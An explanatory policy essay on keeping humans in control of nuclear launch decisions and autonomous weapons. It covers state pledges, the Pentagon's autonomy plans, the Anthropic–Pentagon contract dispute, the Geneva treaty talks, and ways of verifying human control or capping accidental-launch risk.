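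Like Perimeter, this system passes authority to officers who have lost contact with their leaders. But a submarine commander is not under attack and can spend days listening for radio broadcasts and other signs of life. The prime minister also decides in advance whether retaliation would be right, but does not have to commit to a launch before anyone knows what has happened. The letter may forbid retaliation, but an attacker cannot rely on that.

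Delegating launch authority to commanders has a worse record. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Almost the same conditions activate Perimeter's final stage. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, reportedly believed he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with President Kennedy. Communications often failed at the time. Blair wanted the president to revoke any such authority.

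Stronger communications carry the least additional risk. They make a legitimate order more likely to arrive and don't allow anyone new to give one, though a backup route could also carry a mistaken order. If the president's aircraft could stay in the air longer, the president, who has the most authority, would also have more time to find out what had happened.

For the United States and Britain, submarines and reliable communications offer nearly all the benefit of a dead hand without the risk that it starts a war by itself. If a combination of human methods failed to retaliate one time in five, the threshold for launching on warning would still be about 97%, using the earlier figures. An attacker considering a decapitation strike would face an 80% chance of destruction, which should deter almost anyone.

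The choice was harder for the Soviet Union. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet geography made it difficult to deploy submarines, so the country relied more on large missiles in silos, which were also cheaper. The choice is harder still for a state with a small arsenal and no submarines that can reliably hide. In 2022, North Korea passed a law requiring an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not say a machine would launch the strike, and it may refer to standing orders for officers. But North Korea has the most to gain from a dead hand, because its leaders have good reason to fear they would not survive the start of a war. It also has few sensors to help it tell a real nuclear attack from a false alarm.

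## What states have promised about human control

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and India) have said publicly that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their promises cover different parts of the decision, and no inspectors check compliance. Governments have promised less about other weapons, and the United States is preparing to automate those further.

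### Nuclear promises

The broadest promise covers both the information leaders receive and the decision they make. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. "Informing" should include the warning of an attack, but the three governments have not publicly defined "critical". An official could argue that software that sorts satellite signals is critical because a president might act on the result, or that it is routine data processing.

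American law is narrower. In its defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That principle covers the launch, but not software that helps persuade a president to order one. A 2023 bill would have banned federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

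The Biden administration had also forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from nuclear decisions. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance in June 2026. That probably ended the explicit ban, though the policy in the defence act still stands.

China's promise dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary made the same point. A president who approved a launch after reading a misleading AI summary would still satisfy this wording. A leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system might too, since a person would have made that choice.

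In October 2026, India told a UN committee that it supported the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (The Tribune, *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*). It acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions" but did not say which uses it would avoid.

| Statement | What it rules out | What it allows | What it leaves undefined |
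|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Removing people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision | AI that assists people with warning and planning | Which actions are critical |
| United States and China, November 2024 | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | AI that assesses a warning or recommends a response | Whether switching on automatic retaliation counts as human control |
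| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command and communications systems without human control and oversight | AI inside those systems | How much control people need, and at which steps |
| India, October 2026 | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning and command | What a person must know or do for the decision to be theirs |
| Parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons outside human control | AI in command systems, though the parties warn that it could raise the risk | What counts as human control |

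None of these statements is legally binding. They may still have some effect, because an officer or engineer who objects to an automated launch system can point to the government's public promise. Most leaders also want to keep launch decisions for themselves, so they have a reason to honor the promise even without inspections. That reason is weakest for leaders who expect to be killed at the start of a war.

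### The vote at the United Nations

The General Assembly resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It passed in December 2025 with 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

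Three of these six states had promised human control in 2022, so the vote does not show that the six want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The UN's account does not include the opponents' reasons, but the wording suggests some possible ones. It covers whole systems instead of particular decisions, so a government might worry that it would include equipment that automatically relays messages. Nuclear-armed states may also have disliked the reference to eliminating their weapons, or a demand that came largely from countries without any.

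At a conference in December 2026, the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their concern about AI extended to early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Russia does not seem to have made a promise like China's, which matters because Russia has Perimeter. A meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 was an opportunity to obtain one.

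The joint declaration by the United States, China and Russia does not mention AI. Its four points, which the Greek newspaper Ta Nea sets out in *Κοινή διακήρυξη Ουάσινγκτον, Πεκίνου και Μόσχας για την ενέργεια και τα πυρηνικά* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments published similar versions.

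The leaders repeated a sentence from a 1985 American-Soviet statement, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, so the subject may come up in later talks.

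An earlier statement, made in January 2022 by the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, was more specific about accidents. The five said they intended to strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. The Venezuelan newspaper Últimas Noticias printed the text in *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. It does not mention AI either, but a launch caused by faulty software would presumably count as unintended, which makes the statement the nearest thing to a Russian commitment on human control.

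### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. According to Tan, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and where it operates.

There is a good reason for this flexibility, since a ship shooting down missiles needs a different rule from an aircraft looking for people in a city. But violations are hard to prove when the standard varies with circumstances. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, the Pentagon could say that the commander had exercised the appropriate level of judgment before launching it, and outsiders would have no fixed standard for disputing that.

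Tan gives an example that the directive does not settle. A commander orders a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the directive allows the swarm to search for them one by one. If so, software would decide which tanks belonged to the formation, although a person selected the original target.

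Tan takes the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. He notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly, but he knows of no reports to the contrary.

### Preparing for AI that initiates attacks

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrinal guide to choosing targets but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a report published by NDTV. The guide describes current systems as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions. It also foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

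The passage is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same guide warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, says automation cannot replace human thinking, and holds commanders responsible for following the laws of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes present practice, so it does not conflict with the doctrine's forecast. Like the nuclear promise, it relies on the word "critical" without defining it.

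Rules to fit these plans were due in September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required yearly reviews after that. The new version had to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. That condition concerns who is in charge, and the Pentagon could meet it with either a stronger or a weaker requirement for human judgment.

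The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced an update by early December. An unannounced update may still exist, since the public did not know about the targeting guide for about two months. The 2023 directive is the latest public version.

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to field such weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. Its approved mission is to help the armed forces build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons.

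Vincent writes that Congress must authorise the new command. The National Law Review says the president could establish it himself and notify Congress within 60 days, though some of the command's planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Congress will therefore probably have some influence over the command and could attach conditions about human control.

The command does not change who may approve an attack, and many uncrewed weapons have a remote pilot. But one person can control only a limited number of drones at once. If the command fields them in large numbers, the armed forces will need either many more operators or drones with more autonomy.

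### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a military supplier, tried to impose a limit that American policy did not contain. It wanted its contract to say that the military would not use its AI in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said the company had to permit any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

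Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide what the armed forces could do. It also feared that a supplier might restrict its software when the military needed it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different questions. Anthropic could be right about reliability even if the Pentagon was right that a private company should not set military policy. "Any lawful use" was also a weak assurance of human control, because American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

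After the talks failed, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump also tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

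The majority on the Washington court saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would change Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not decide whether autonomous weapons were safe or whether the government should use them.

Trump's June memorandum makes it harder for any company to impose such a limit. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, contracts must ensure that no supplier can disable or substantially change a military AI system on its own, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The rule against disabling systems has a clear safety benefit, because many people could die if a missile defence stopped working during an attack. But the rule also removes one outside check on what the military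 does with the software.

A company's limit would not have been a strong safeguard, because it would have applied only to that company's products, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Anthropic might also have struggled to find out how its model was being used on a secret network. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should write the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law. A law would bind every supplier and be harder for a president to change than a directive.

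### What the Geneva talks agreed

An international treaty could set limits for many countries at once. The main negotiations on one take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a new rule.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping the majority of states at a 2021 conference from opening negotiations on a treaty. The United States instead proposed a non-binding code of conduct, which got little support. The conference gave experts ten days in 2022 to discuss possible measures.

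The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a stronger but still ambiguous result. Experts have two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and, according to Anews, to recommend whether it should be binding. They had already agreed on possible elements of its text without settling its legal status.

As part of the compromise, the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, while most countries supported one. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

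The mandate creates no new restrictions, but it requires governments to work on a text, which is more than they agreed to in 2021. In 2028 the states that opposed a binding treaty will still be able to block one, so supporters may have to choose between a weak agreement that includes the main military powers and a strong one without them. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated those treaties outside the Convention, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

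### Arguments about a treaty

Supporters of new rules want them in place before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, argued before the conference that these weapons could kill unlawfully and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The UN human rights office also worries that armed groups and criminals will obtain weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

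The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. This could still allow ships' missile defences.

Opponents of a binding treaty have long argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapons they use. The United States adds that automation can make attacks more accurate, so a broad ban might prevent weapons that would spare civilians. Governments also fear that if they gave up faster weapons, a rival would secretly keep its own.

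Existing law applies, but it was written mainly to protect victims of war and contains little about how a war escalates. The invented exchange in the strait began when an autonomous boat sank another uncrewed boat, an act that may harm no civilian and break no humanitarian law. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would not cover it either. To reduce the risk of catastrophe, a treaty would also need to limit where and for how long autonomous weapons may operate, and whether they may fire back without permission. The Red Cross has suggested limits on area and duration, though mainly to protect civilians.

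### Why human control is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, few and hard to replace quickly. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could check how many warheads a missile carried. Nobody can count human decisions in the same way, because two drones may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for human approval.

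A government could show inspectors a drone that needs human approval to attack, then change the setting soon after they leave. Examining the software would not solve this unless inspectors could also confirm that every drone was running it and would keep running it. An army at war might also change the setting for an understandable reason, such as enemy jamming that cuts its radio links.

Nuclear command is even harder to inspect. A state that showed a rival exactly how its warnings and orders travel would reveal which links to attack. Its second strike would be less secure, which could increase the pressure to launch early. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, accept that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control.

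One partial solution is to keep proof of individual decisions. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon system make a sealed record of the human order behind an attack. The state would keep the record secret but send an international body a "hash", a short code calculated from the record. Changing the record would change the hash. If another country later challenged an attack, the state could show inspectors the original record, and they could recalculate the hash to confirm that the record was unaltered.

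Such records could expose a false account written after the attack, but they could not reveal attacks that a state never recorded. They would also be weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement. A record that someone pressed "approve" after two seconds proves that a human was in the loop, but not that the human checked anything. The records would also have to include the time spent and the information on the screen.

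States could also agree to measures that inspectors can see, such as storing warheads away from missiles, so that a launch would take hours whatever the software recommended. Since 1998 India has sponsored a UN resolution calling on states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. Storing warheads separately would give people time to notice a mistake, though it would not ensure that they made the decision. But land-based missiles could not be launched in time to escape a surprise attack, so the measure suits states with submarines that can survive one.

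### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose judging nuclear command systems by their results as well as by whether a person is involved. A state would have to keep the probability of an accidental nuclear launch below an agreed limit, such as 1 in 10 million a year. It could use any mix of people and machines that met the limit.

The idea comes from nuclear power. American regulators once mainly told companies which safety features a reactor needed. By 1986, they had also set a target for the result, less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan illustrate the approach with a regulator's skydiving example. A rule might require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether the skydiver or an automatic device opens it.

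Engineers would estimate the probability with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning software reports an attack that isn't happening once every ten years. An independent system misses one such error in 100, officers miss one in 20 of those that remain, and a leader who receives the false warning launches one time in ten. The yearly risk is

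0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

This is 50 times the proposed limit. The tree also shows possible improvements, such as an independent system that misses fewer errors. Engineers would have to repeat the calculation for every kind of fault and add the results.

As with the Cold War alarms, safeguards may fail together, for example if officers are more likely to accept an error that a second computer has also accepted. If they accept half of these errors instead of one in 20, the yearly risk rises to 1 in 20,000. Measuring the officers' performance on ordinary errors would not reveal this.

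Nobody could confirm such a low risk by observation. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 10 million a year, a government would need about 30 million years without an accident. It would have to rely on the event tree instead, and only some of the numbers in the tree can be measured. Engineers can run old sensor data through the software to count its false alarms, and can plant errors in exercises to see how often officers catch them. But they have no good way to measure how often a president would launch after a false warning.

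Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the chance of a mistaken American or Russian launch was 0.9% a year, which is 90,000 times the proposed limit. Even the bottom of their 90% range, 0.02%, is 2,000 times the limit. Those figures may be far too high, but they are for systems with people in charge. Either nuclear command has never come close to meeting the limit, or our estimates are too poor for us to tell.

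Numerical targets have some precedent in nuclear weapons. Since 1968 the United States has required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. But engineers can test a bomb's switches and circuits thousands of times, and those tests do not depend on anyone's judgement in a crisis.

The limit would also need a definition of "accidental". A missile that fires because of a computer fault clearly counts. It is less clear whether a launch counts when a president orders it after reading a false AI summary, though that may be the more likely danger. A state could claim to meet the limit by classifying every launch ordered by a person as deliberate.

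Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational failures badly, and that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be useful, because it would show that a promise of human control does not by itself make the risk acceptably low. That is a good reason to do the calculation, but an uncertain estimate is a poor basis for removing the human requirement. If a government replaced people because the estimate was below the limit, and the estimate was wrong, it would have lost a safeguard that might have worked.

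Their broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is easier to test. A government could compare the risk with and without the software. It would not need to know the chance that a leader launches, provided the software did not affect that chance. Suppose the software halves the number of false warnings but makes officers three times as likely to miss that a remaining warning is false. The risk rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the software is more accurate than what it replaced.

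The comparison fails if leaders trust the software's warnings more than they trusted the old ones, and exercises could only partly measure that difference in trust. Neither government could check the other's figures without learning how the other's nuclear command works. A numerical limit would therefore be more useful as a standard for a country's own engineers than as a promise to its rivals.
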